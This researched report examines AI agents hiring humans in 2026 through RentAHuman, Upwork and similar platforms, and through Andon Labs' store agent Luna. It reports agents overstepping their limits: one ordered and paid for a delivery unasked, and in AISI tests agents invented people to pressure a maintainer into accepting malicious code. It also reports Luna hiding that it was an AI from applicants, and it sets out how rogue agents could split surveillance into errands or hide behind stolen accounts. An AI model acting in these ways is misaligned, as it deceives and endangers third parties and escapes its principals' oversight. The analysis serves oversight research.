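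Little had improved by October. Four people who offered their services on the site told the Spanish newspaper El País that they had done little or no work there and that none of it had come from an AI, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, an AI researcher, was not paid for some tasks and was paid for others only after chasing the money. His account held $3. Jorge Armando Sánchez, a filmmaker, applied to make a video for about $300 and got no answer, so he never found out who would have hired him or who was supposed to pay.

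These workers may be right that no AI hired them, but they couldn't have been certain, because RentAHuman relies on clients to say whether they are humans or agents.

### The sign in Budapest and the walk in Porto

In autumn 2026, someone was paid $70 to stand in a square in central Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job" in Hungarian and English. The client was Peter Weiler, an artist and doctoral student at the Moholy-Nagy University of Art and Design, who had come across RentAHuman during his research and wanted to try it. Pérez Colomé (2026) reported this in *Hire a human*, for El País.

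Similar jobs had been on the site since its launch, when an AI called Symbient offered $100 to someone who would hold a nearly identical sign in a crowded place. In Budapest, though, Weiler himself decided to hire someone. He was paying to make it look as though an AI was the employer, and passers-by had no way of knowing that. Counting photographs of such signs would therefore be an unreliable way to measure how often AI hires people, because the count would include art projects and advertisements.

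Pérez Colomé also describes a listing in Porto, Portugal, that paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The worker had to be respectful and keep out of the way of traffic. The listing didn't explain what the task was for, and somebody did it.

The job could easily have had an innocent purpose. The client might have been a robotics company that wanted footage of people walking, another artist, or a developer testing whether the site worked. But a harmless job reveals little about the client, because someone with a bad purpose can also ask for harmless things. JURIST gives the example of a person who wants to track someone's movements and leaves the details to an agent. The agent could pay one worker to note when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to check which car is parked outside a house.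 Each worker would have an ordinary errand, and only the agent and its user would see the combined answers. Nothing suggests that the Porto job was part of such a scheme, but the person walking in circles would have had no way to tell if it was.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, though as the founder of a marketplace for AI agents he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. The researcher Iman YeckehZaare's count of 779 listings also suggests that humans post most of them, although nobody outside the company can check the labels the count relies on. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that 99 of 303 bounties came through programmatic channels, meaning an API key or an MCP connection rather than a web page.

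### Theatre, or practice in taking orders from AI

This evidence could mean that the marketplaces are mostly for show. Humans post most of the jobs, several of the best-known AI employers were publicity stunts, and few of the registered workers have ever been paid. If so, a rogue agent on RentAHuman would have few genuine agents to hide among. The site might also be small enough to monitor. The reporter counted about a hundred new listings a week in its early weeks, few enough for three employees to have read them all.

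This is probably right about how much hiring by agents took place on these sites in 2026. But a rogue agent could hide among human clients as well as other agents. Workers get a stream of odd little jobs from clients they can't see, and to them an artist pretending to be an AI looks much like an AI running an errand for its owner. The publicity stunts may even have made workers less suspicious. A worker who got a strange request from a self-described AI could reasonably assume that a start-up was behind it, and in Rogers's experience one always was.

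The sign-up figures overstate the evidence for the other reading, which is that the sites made it normal to take instructions from an AI the worker knows nothing about, even though they offered little real work. Many people registered out of curiosity, and hardly any have had the chance to find out whether they would do what an AI told them. Rogers had the chance, but was put off by Adi's messages and ignored them. Workers on Mechanical Turk had also done jobs for unknown clients for years before these sites appeared.

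RentAHuman did make it possible for an employer to admit to being an AI and still attract applicants. An agent there doesn't need a cover story like the one GPT-4 gave the TaskRabbit worker, because people join the site expecting to work for software. The agent would need to lie only if a worker asked who owned it.

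## What audits of the listings showed about who was hiring

Two studies in 2026 systematically examined RentAHuman's public listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, examined 303 listings from February, mainly to find out how people could abuse the site. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May to find out what workers had to reveal or do to prove they had finished a job. Both studies also recorded information about who had posted each listing, though not the same information. They are the best available evidence on how much of the site's demand came from AI agents, but neither measured the share of jobs that an AI decided to post.

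### Counting listings by how they reached the site

On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that RentAHuman's API made public, the oldest from 5 February. The site's homepage advertised 12,049 bounties that day. A single bounty can have places for hundreds of people, and the 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places between them, so the homepage figure seems to have been a count of places rather than jobs. The totals of about 11,000 bounties that journalists quoted around that time may also have been counts of places, in which case the site had only a few hundred jobs on offer.

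Every listing included the ID of the account that posted it. The ID began with "agent" if the account used an MCP connection, "apikey" if it used an API key, and "user" if a person or a program had logged in through a web browser. These prefixes match three ways of logging in, so Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that RentAHuman's server assigns them and that a poster can't choose a misleading one. They found that 47 of the 303 listings came from MCP connections, 52 from API keys and 204 from browsers, so 99 listings (33%) came through programmatic channels.

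This is the minimum number of listings that software posted, because an agent that can use a browser could fill in the web form as a person would, and its listings would be counted among the 204.

The number of programmatic listings, 99, could be higher or lower than the number that AIs thought of by themselves. Someone might tell an assistant to advertise a $40 cleaning job for Saturday, read the draft and approve it, and the identifier would still begin with "agent". A programmer could post their own job with a few lines of code and get "apikey". In principle, people could have asked for all 99, and agents using browsers could have come up with many of the other listings. A Vietnamese news story, Kenh14's *Thực tế khắc nghiệt khi con người làm thuê cho AI*, reported that AI agents initiated 32% of the jobs and people posted 68% manually. The data don't establish either claim.

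The 33% share also depended on the dates covered and on a few busy accounts. More than half of the listings dated from 5–9 February, when about 39% came through programmatic channels. After that, the share fell to 24%. Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 programmatic listings, and the busiest posted 20. Without that account, the overall share would have been 28%.

By the researchers' most generous figure, recorded hires filled only 295 of the 12,049 places in these advertisements, or about 2%. Listings posted from browsers had a larger share of their places filled than those posted through API keys or MCP connections, so software may account for less of the hiring than of the advertising. But some people probably worked without being hired, as 35 of 37 jobs marked "completed" had no worker on record. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot,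 but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

### Labels that called nearly every requester human

RentAHuman also attaches a requester type to each listing. In February the type was "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels. Two of the remaining three were labelled "other" and one "founder". So no public listing was labelled as posted by an agent, even though the marketplace was built for AI agents.

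The site's own instructions to developers suggest how an agent's listing could end up labelled "human". In the examples in Pkg Stats' *RentAHuman MCP Server*, whoever posts the bounty fills in the requester type, and the sample answer is "clawdbot", the name of an agent program. A second set of instructions, published under the founder's account and copied in Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman*, lists the fields for a new bounty but omits the requester type. Agents that followed this second set would have left the type blank, and Mehta and Deshkumar describe "human" as the default for programmatic listings. These instructions may be newer than the February listings, but they make carelessness a more likely explanation than deceit.

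Names were no more reliable. The busiest MCP account posted its 20 listings under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that software was rotating names to make the listings harder to link. This is possible, but "User" and "Claude" look more like defaults filled in by a program. Anyone who wanted to avoid recognition could instead have used separate identities, since Pkg Stats shows that a single installation can create several, each with its own cryptographic key, and switch between them. The key lets the site recognise a returning identity but doesn't establish who is behind it. The ten MCP identifiers in the sample could therefore belong to fewer than ten requesters.

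### Bursts, templates and callback addresses

Since the prefixes couldn't show whether anyone had typed a listing by hand, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs of automation.

Among programmatic listings, 42% appeared within a minute of the one before, compared with 17% of those from browsers. Chance alone should have put the browser listings closer together, because there were twice as many of them over the same two weeks. The account with 20 listings typically left 28 seconds between them. Few people could write a job advertisement that quickly, though they could paste one in.

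They then looked for reused wording. A program scored how similar each pair of listing titles was, from 0 to 1. Grouping titles that scored above 0.7 produced 55 sets of near-duplicates across the whole sample, including repeated phone-checking and photo-collecting jobs from single API keys. The researchers consider the titles too uniform for people writing each listing independently. I agree, but a person who needs the same job done in ten towns would also copy and paste, so this is the weakest of the three signs.

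The last sign was a callback address, a web address where the worker sends the result so that a program can collect it. Thirty-three listings contained outside links, and 13 of these were programmatic. A link alone is weak evidence, but a few addresses pointed to software running on somebody's own computer, which is hard to explain unless a program wrote the listing.

Together, the signs are good evidence that software posted many of these listings without a person typing them, but a person may still have asked for them. For example, a manager might check and approve twenty errands in a spreadsheet, then tell her agent to post them all. The listings would appear in a burst with nearly identical wording, perhaps with a callback address so that the results went back into the spreadsheet.

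### GroundAssist, "Cursor Agent" and "Clawdia"

A system called GroundAssist posted the listings with callback addresses on somebody's own computer. At least seven of its listings asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours, and report the number they had dialled, the time of the call and the hours. Some of the addresses were temporary ones that developers use to make a program on their own machine reachable from the internet. Others were the address that a computer uses to refer to itself. If a worker opened one of those on a phone, the phone would try to connect to itself, so the result could never reach GroundAssist.

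Mehta and Deshkumar describe GroundAssist as a closed loop, in which software sends out questions and takes in the answers without anyone reading them. That may have been the plan, but an address that can't work suggests an unfinished test more than a finished system, and a program in testing usually has a developer nearby. Although GroundAssist is the clearest example in the sample of a machine giving people instructions, a principal was probably nearby.

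"Cursor Agent" was one of two names on an MCP account that posted seven software and design jobs. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The researchers suggest that such assistants could hand some of their work to strangers, "potentially without developer awareness". If that happened here, the listings were attempts at overstepping hires. But the developer might have asked for the listings or been testing the connection. The instructions that Pkg Stats reproduces explain how to run RentAHuman's package inside Cursor, and suggest testing it by asking the editor's chat to rent a human for a quick task.

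"Clawdia" almost certainly posted the listing that Krook reproduces, in which "My human David" wanted a cold soft drink brought to him in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of human review in it. If anything, the wording suggests that there was some, since it names a principal, real or not, and gives his location.

They nevertheless treat "Cursor Agent" and "Clawdia" as suggestive evidence that agents used the site in ways their principals didn't expect or approve, though they admit that people could have been behind both. "Suggestive" seems too strong, because the listings didn't include the agents' instructions, and without those we can't tell whether an agent went beyond them.

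Another agent, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and explained, "I need a body." The researchers take the technical detail and the account's rapid posting as signs that an AI wrote the advertisement on its own. An AI probably did write it, but the specifications included screw positions and camera holes, so somebody presumably owned, or planned to buy, the parts that would go inside.

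### Abusive listings and rules to catch them

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 listings and marked those that seemed relevant to security. After settling their disagreements, they sorted the abusive ones into six classes:

- opening online accounts in bulk for somebody else (8 listings)
- impersonating someone in job interviews or at work (4)
- gathering or checking facts in the real world, which they call reconnaissance (12)
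- following and commenting on social media for pay (5)
- helping with the one-time codes that protect logins (1)
- signing up to financial services through referral links (5).

Some of these were plainly dishonest. One requester offered $60 an hour for a person to attend all of someone else's interviews and daily team meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". The reconnaissance class is more doubtful, since seven of its twelve listings were GroundAssist's calls to the library and another asked for a photograph of a glacier with location data. A more worrying one asked workers to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. The researchers could judge each listing only by its text, and they also counted the one about "Clawdia" and her soft drink as relevant to security.

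The type of abuse is also a poor guide to whether an agent or a person was hiring. Referral sign-ups and reconnaissance came disproportionately through programmatic channels, but the interview impersonation came through the ordinary web page, as did the example of account creation that the researchers reproduce.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its six classes add up to 35 listings, or 33 if the two listings that the researchers put in two classes are counted once, but its test of screening rules counts 51 abusive listings. The missing 18 or so were probably low-paid jobs with many openings, because the rule for those caught 34 of the 51, more than the six classes contain. The share of abusive listings was therefore either 11% or 17%. Both are well below the third or so of jobs on Freelancer.com that looked illegitimate around 2011, although the two teams used different criteria.

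There are smaller discrepancies too:

- Total applications appear as both 50,953 and 29,953. The lower number matches the breakdown by channel, and the gap is exactly 21,000, so the higher one is probably a slip.
- The figure of 295 appears both as the number of listings with at least one worker and as the number of places filled. It can't be the number of listings, since 168 of the 303 were still open. Even as a count of places it doesn't fit the overall fill rate of 0.8% given elsewhere, which would mean about 96.
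- The researchers report agreement of 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also report disagreeing on 24 listings, which can't give more than about 0.84. With abuse as rare as it was here, it would be nearer 0.72. That is still decent agreement.

None of this affects the count of 99 programmatic listings, which adds up. It does mean that the abuse figures are only approximate.

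Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple rules that screened for requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, login codes, demands for secrecy or impersonation, low pay combined with many places, and paid social-media follows. Together, the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive.

This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same listings, so they already knew what the rules had to find. They argue that finishing the labels first avoided circularity. This did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels, but the rules could still fit quirks of these 303 listings. The researchers also reclassified two borderline listings as confirmed abuse only after the rules had caught them, and didn't count obvious tests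 and spam as false positives. The test shows that RentAHuman could have removed its crudest abuse with very little effort. It doesn't show how often the rules would be wrong on new listings, and even a low error rate could mean many mistakes on a larger site.

The rules wouldn't help much in finding a rogue agent anyway, because they flag suspicious jobs. The errand with the parcel and the station locker has one opening, pays $30 and requires no outside contact or secrecy, so it would pass all seven rules no matter who posted it.

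### The listings from May

YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, gathered 981 listings on 31 May 2026, 980 from RentAHuman and one from Human Pages. GoHireHumans had no jobs then and only four by August, when Human Pages had none open. The collection was incomplete because some searches failed, including every search limited to the "recruiting" category. About a fifth of the listings were promotions, people offering their own services, or posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything, and removing them left 779. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of these, so the study again covered advertisements rather than hires.

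Two coders independently read each listing in full and answered 13 yes-or-no questions about it. Eleven were about the evidence a worker had to provide, such as a photo, a location or proof of identity. The other two were about whether the job involved repeated checks and whether the worker had to do something in the physical world. The coders also scored the total burden from 0 to 5. The parcel errand would probably get 3, with two points for requiring a photo and one for combining proof with physical action. A third person made the final decision on 873 of the 981 listings, including all those on which the coders disagreed.

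An earlier round of coding had relied on incomplete information, so YeckehZaare had new coders redo all of it. They gave exactly the same burden score to 82% of the listings. Nearly half of the 779 jobs required physical action, and 31% required proof of identity.

This care went only into describing the jobs. For the requesters, YeckehZaare had only the unchecked labels in the sites' own data, which came from users or the platform. In those data, 676 requesters were labelled human, 72 an agent or bot, and 31 "other".

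Overall burden was about the same in both groups, with a score of 4 or 5 for 58.3% of agent-labelled listings and 55.9% of human-labelled ones. Physical action was much more common in the agent-labelled group, at 75.0% against 44.7%. After seeing these results, YeckehZaare defined a combined measure that counted any listing involving physical action, proof of location or repeated checks. It counted 75.0% of agent-labelled listings (54 of 72) and 55.3% of human-labelled ones (374 of 676).

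YeckehZaare rightly treats the idea that agents hire people mainly for physical jobs as a hypothesis, not a finding. The pattern would make sense, since agents can do a lot of online work themselves.

One weakness of the three-feature measure is that it was chosen after the data were collected. There are 286 ways to choose three features out of 13, and some of them would probably show a gap between the groups by chance. The 54 agent-labelled listings that met the measure were the same 54 that required physical action, so the other two features did not change the count. The combined measure showed a smaller gap between the groups than physical action alone.

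The 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 displayed names, and half of them appeared under one name. That name accounted for 25 of the 28 agent-labelled listings with repeated checks. Without it, repeated checks were less common among agent-labelled listings than human-labelled ones. The same name also appeared on 13 human-labelled listings. Either different requesters shared the name, or the site labelled a single requester as human on some listings and as an agent on others.

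YeckehZaare allowed for this by treating each name as a single unit. The test randomly reversed the contributions of different names many times, and chance produced a gap as large as the real one in fewer than 1% of trials. The gap also grew when YeckehZaare left out every name that carried both labels, so the one prolific name doesn't explain it. But these calculations can't correct for having picked the measure after looking at the data.

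The type of work may explain much of the difference. Research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings, and all 30 met the combined measure. Of the other 42, 24 (57%) did, close to the share for all human-labelled listings. When YeckehZaare left out fieldwork and compared listings within the same category, agent-labelled listings had 1.9 times the odds of meeting the measure. The plausible range was 0.8 to 4.3, which includes 1, the value for no difference. So the pattern could come from a few fieldwork projects that happened to use agents.

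Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't help a worker much. Nearly seven times as many human-labelled listings as agent-labelled ones met the measure, because there were so many more human-labelled listings overall.

### Why 33% and 9% aren't comparable

One study found that 33% of listings in February arrived through an API key or MCP connection, and the other found that 9% in May had a label saying "agent" or "bot". Because these are different measures, they don't show that the share of jobs posted by agents fell from a third to 9%.

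| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 303 | 779 |
| Arrived by API key or MCP | 99 (33%) | not reported |
| Labelled agent or bot | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Labelled human | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |

The rise in agents' share of the labels, from nothing to 9%, isn't reliable evidence of the opposite trend either. RentAHuman might have changed how it assigned labels, or more requesters might have filled them in. YeckehZaare also removed promotional posts, which Mehta and Deshkumar kept. It would help to compare the share of listings that came through programmatic channels, but YeckehZaare doesn't give that figure for May.

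No later audit of the listings seems to have come out by early December 2026. The mix of requesters may well have changed by then, because RentAHuman now invites people to post jobs directly as well as through their agents.

### What the listings couldn't show

Neither study could show whether a listing had a principal, or whether that principal knew about the listing or had approved it. These facts distinguish approved, standing-authority, overstepping and rogue hires. Any of the four could have a programmatic or browser prefix, and an "agent" or "human" label.

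According to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer who connected it. This is probably true, since many of the known cases led back to a start-up or a hobbyist, but neither audit could test it. In those cases, someone had looked beyond the listing and found details that a prefix or a label wouldn't show. Rogers learned that his flower delivery was a marketing stunt only after he had taken the job. The people behind the lobster release said that their AI had made most of the decisions, including choosing the worker from dozens of applicants, while they supervised and told it about images and videos it couldn't see, according to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*.

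It isn't clear that every agent account was linked to a person. Open Skill Index reproduces a rule that an agent needs a linked operator account before it can post a bounty, but the instructions on Pkg Stats let an agent register by itself. If the stricter rule applied in February or May, RentAHuman would have had an operator on file for each listing from an agent. But linking happens only once, and after that the operator might approve every job, set a budget and stop checking, or forget that the agent is still running.

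## Hiring through ordinary assistants and freelance platforms, from April 2026

Two months after RentAHuman opened, people could start hiring freelancers from inside the AI assistants they already used. Upwork, where businesses find programmers, designers, accountants and other professionals, was apparently the first large platform to allow this. Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 active clients in the second quarter of the year. An assistant there works through a client's own account, so a principal is normally on record before it acts. How much that principal sees of each hire depends on which steps the assistant can complete, and these changed during 2026.

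### Upwork inside ChatGPT and Claude

Upwork launched its app for ChatGPT on 9 April. A user connected the app once, then typed "@Upwork" followed by a request, such as finding a developer to build a customer support assistant. ChatGPT could show suitable freelancers or draft a job post, but it couldn't hire anyone. The user had to go to Upwork's own site to publish the post or contact anyone, according to The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026). Upwork said its own AI agent, Uma, then helped to define the project and write the contract there.

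The connector for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, followed on 17 June and worked much the same way. Upwork said in its announcement that a user could describe a project, get a shortlist and create a job post in the conversation, then go to Upwork to make the hire.

Both assistants can now do more. Upwork's current help pages for ChatGPT and Claude divide the work like this:

| Step | ChatGPT, April 2026 | ChatGPT now | Claude now |
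|---|---|---|---|
| Find freelancers | in the chat | in the chat | in the chat |
| Publish a job | on Upwork | in the chat, after the user confirms | in the chat, after the user confirms |
| Invite a freelancer | on Upwork | in the chat | in the chat, after the user confirms |
| Send an offer | on Upwork | on Upwork | unclear |
| Fund escrow or approve a payment | on Upwork | on Upwork | on Upwork |

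The main change is that a job can go live without the client visiting Upwork. The page for Claude is inconsistent about this, because according to a later answer, clients will still publish the job on Upwork. That answer is probably left over from the June launch. The page is also unclear about whether Claude can send offers. Claude can prepare one, and sending it isn't listed among the steps that the client must finish on the website.

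Someone who makes a fixed-price hire through ChatGPT therefore has to take at least three steps: confirm the job post in the chat, send the offer on Upwork and put the money into escrow there. If a person really does all three, the hire is approved, and it is better documented than most on RentAHuman.

### The MCP server

On 10 August, Upwork opened an MCP server, which lets other AI tools connect to the marketplace as well. In the company's example, a founder building a product with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks Claude to find someone on Upwork to test a feature before it ships. The agent writes a job post, finds qualified freelancers, summarises their proposals as they arrive and drafts an offer. Upwork doesn't mention the agent sending offers.

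The announcement's clearest account of the confirmation steps comes from a customer, Rohit Singh, the founder of Populosof. He said he sees a preview of every action that changes anything, and nothing happens until he explicitly confirms it. If this is true for all users, then users approve every hire made through the server. But a testimonial in a press release isn't a technical guarantee, and the help page for Claude mentions a draft only for "most" actions.

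ChatGPT and Claude can ask the user to confirm in the chat. But Upwork's announcement invites connections from any product that supports MCP, which could include a program someone has written for themselves, and Upwork doesn't explain there how its server would verify that a human had confirmed. Such a program might be able to confirm its own drafts. It would still have to complete the payment step on the website, which should stop an agent that has no other access to the site.

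Freelancers can use the server too. Their agents can look for suitable jobs, draft proposals and submit finished work, although freelancers must personally accept offers on Upwork's site. One agent could therefore write a job post that another agent answers, while the humans on both sides do little more than confirm. As on Mechanical Turk in its last years, when an agent hires a person, that person's software may do most of the work.

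In November, Upwork began a public test of Upwork Now, which matches clients with freelancers who are online and ready to start. Clients can use it through their AI tools. Upwork reports that clients in early testing typically hired in under 30 minutes, but a footnote limits the data to those who hired within an hour of turning the feature on, so the figure leaves out clients who took longer or never found someone. Still, some clients did hire very quickly, the fastest in under ten minutes. For an agent that gets stuck halfway through a job, a freelancer who can be hired that fast is much more practical than one who replies the next day.

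### Agents that use the client's own login

Peter Sanborn, Upwork's chief business officer, said the company built the server because during 2026 it had started seeing "AI agents attempting to log into Upwork on their users' behalf" to look for people to hire. He didn't say how many there were, how Upwork recognised them or whether any got in. He was also announcing a product that met this demand, so he had a reason to make it sound important. But the claim is easy to believe, because by then many people had agents that could operate a browser.

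It implies that some people were trying to hire through agents before Upwork had given agents an official way to do it, and that Upwork noticed only some of them. A website can recognise an agent that identifies itself, connects from a data centre or fails a security check. An agent that works in the user's own browser may do none of these things, and it doesn't have to log in because the user already has.

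Suppose the founder's agent posts the testing job this way, from the founder's usual computer and under the founder's name, with their reviews and payment card attached. A freelancer would see an established client. Upwork would probably see an ordinary visit to its website, with no API key or MCP connection to show that software was involved. RentAHuman's listings had the same gap, but it matters more on Upwork, where hiring through a browser has been normal for years. Anyone checking whether the founder had authorised the job would need the founder's instructions and the agent's log.

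An agent with a browser might also get through the payment page by itself, as on RentAHuman. A click there is good evidence that the client's account was used, but weaker evidence that the client was the one using it.

An agent that nobody controlled would have no user's account to hire through, so it would have to open its own and pass Upwork's identity checks, or take over someone else's. A stolen account with years of good reviews would be as excellent a cover for an AI as for a human fraudster.

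### Fiverr and Malt

Fiverr, a marketplace known for small jobs such as logos and blog posts, also has a connector for Claude. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins*, a directory of more than 1,100 services, describes the connector's purpose as "Find and hire freelancers". The entry doesn't explain which steps the user has to confirm, whereas the entry for Versine, a service for sending money to friends, states that the user approves every payment in Versine's own app. The directory also includes Check, which lets Claude run payroll and manage workers, so assistants are starting to help with permanent staff as well as freelancers.

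On 3 December, Malt (2026), a European freelance platform that more than 100,000 companies use, launched its own search agent. It asks clients what they want to achieve, writes the project brief and suggests freelancers during the conversation. The client chooses from the results. In a two-month pilot, 30% of hiring managers settled on a shortlist in under three minutes, so at least some probably looked only briefly at each candidate.

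Malt's tool writes for a client who is at the keyboard, and Upwork's connectors can do the same. As these tools spread, AI will draft more job advertisements that people then read and approve. Text that sounds like a chatbot might once have made a freelancer wonder who was hiring, but it is becoming useless as a clue.

### A shop with an AI manager

In all these examples a client wants a particular piece of work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, set a much broader task. It told Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells things like candles, books and board games.

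Responsibility is easy to trace to Andon Labs. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company also obtained the permits, as Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports.

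Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, most lasting 5 to 15 minutes. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Luna hired two people full-time, then failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

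Andon Labs legally employs the new staff and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These were standing-authority hires, since Luna chose the employees itself. But somebody at Andon Labs presumably had to put them on the payroll, so a human would have known about each hire before the first payday.

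The decorators are a purer example. Luna found painters and other contractors through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. The summary doesn't mention a person approving the individual bookings. An audit of marketplaces for agents would have missed these hires, because Luna made them the way any shopkeeper would.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. It left this out when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring someone, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. When one applicant remarked that they couldn't see the interviewer's face, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" That was more honest than GPT-4's reply to the TaskRabbit worker, but Luna said it only after the applicant's remark. *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in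 San Francisco*, from The News International, reports that other applicants never realised. It isn't clear whether anyone told the two successful candidates before they accepted, but they must have found out soon afterwards, since Luna manages them and sends them instructions through Slack.

The agent was authorised, with a lease, a legal employer and two founders who were giving interviews about it. But an applicant would have had good reasons to suspect it was rogue. It kept its camera off in job interviews, concealed that it was an AI, had money and premises, and was recruiting people to do physical work. An authorised agent may hide that it is an AI simply because people are less likely to work for one.

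Andon Labs had much better evidence than the applicants. Its software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with Luna's instructions and alerts the company's staff when Luna breaks a rule. The company could also read Luna's logs, and did so when an employee turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs staff prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan (2026) reported the case in August in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

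The company's staff prompted and checked the dismissal but seem to have left the choice of whom to hire to Luna. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including about staff schedules, and most of them without human input. It says Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or when it is unsure about strategy. The post may overstate how independently the shop runs, because it is the agent's own description and its owners want to show that AI can manage people.

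When a café run by Andon Labs needed a barista, another of the company's agents advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the company announced in September that it was opening up its platform. It also describes the shop as short of customers and losing money fast. Other owners may be slow to copy the shop, but an agent can be useful for finding a painter even if it can't run a shop at a profit.

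### How many hires this adds up to

There seems to be no public figure for how many people have been hired through Upwork's apps or MCP server, or through Fiverr's connector. Upwork's second-quarter results list the launches but don't give user numbers. On the August earnings call, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, described referrals from AI models as one of several "nascent" sources of new clients. Her remark is only a rough guide to the early months, because a referral isn't a hire and she was speaking on the day the MCP server launched. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, covers how AI is changing project budgets and the demand for freelancers, not how many people are hired through these tools.

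The platforms are so large that even light use of assistants would produce many hires. If 1% of Upwork's active clients each made one hire through an assistant, that would be about 7,600 hires, more than the roughly 5,500 jobs completed on RentAHuman by 11 March. Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in the year to September, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026).

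But Fiverr had 3.3 million buyers a year earlier, and Upwork says simpler work is moving to automation. An assistant that can write a blog post or draw a logo has no reason to hire someone to do it. Hires through agents could therefore grow more slowly than the use of agents, and mostly in jobs that need physical presence, a professional's judgement or a human's signature. Those are also among the things an agent without an owner would be most likely to need.

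### More authorised hiring, and better records of some of it

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treated an AI recruiting human help without authorisation as a warning sign. From April 2026, AIs had many more authorised ways to recruit people, and for a much wider range of work, from testing software to painting a shop. A count of people hired by AI would probably have risen after each product launch even without any rogue agents. For people outside the platforms, such as freelancers and journalists, a report that an AI had hired somebody became weaker evidence of a rogue agent.

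It may have become more informative for the platforms. A hire through Upwork's connectors involves an authenticated account, a draft, a confirmation and usually a payment on the website. Upwork hasn't published which of these records it keeps, but if it stores the confirmations, its staff could quickly clear most of the hires that agents make through the official route. They could also look for exceptions, such as an account that confirms every draft within a second at all hours of the night. Such an account might belong to a careless client using a script, but the staff would at least have a short list of accounts to check.

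The records cover only agents that use the connectors. A client in a hurry may let an agent work in the browser instead, and an agent with something to hide would have good reason to work there too. Its job posts would then be mixed in with those that hundreds of thousands of clients make by hand, and Upwork would have no draft or confirmation to compare them with.

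## Agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026, and whether any hired people

Agents exceeded their instructions several times in 2026, sometimes harming other people. In the best-documented cases, agents tried to deceive strangers, removed someone from a waiting list and signed a letter in their owner's name, but there is no sign that they hired anyone. The case closest to a confirmed unauthorised hire happened in February 2025, when a user asked an agent only to find a dozen eggs, and it ordered them and paid someone to deliver them.

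### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what new AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attempt a security challenge on each. It made 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs, and some targeted real people.

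In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people. AISI found no evidence of harm, although it admitted that some attempts nearly succeeded and failed only because somebody was careful.

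The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agents to think they couldn't solve it by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that the people were real.

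Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents tested this way attacked real targets. He is probably right about the hacking, since AISI had set a hacking task and left internet access open. The setup explains the invented people less well, because AISI hadn't expected the agents to direct their efforts at humans.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

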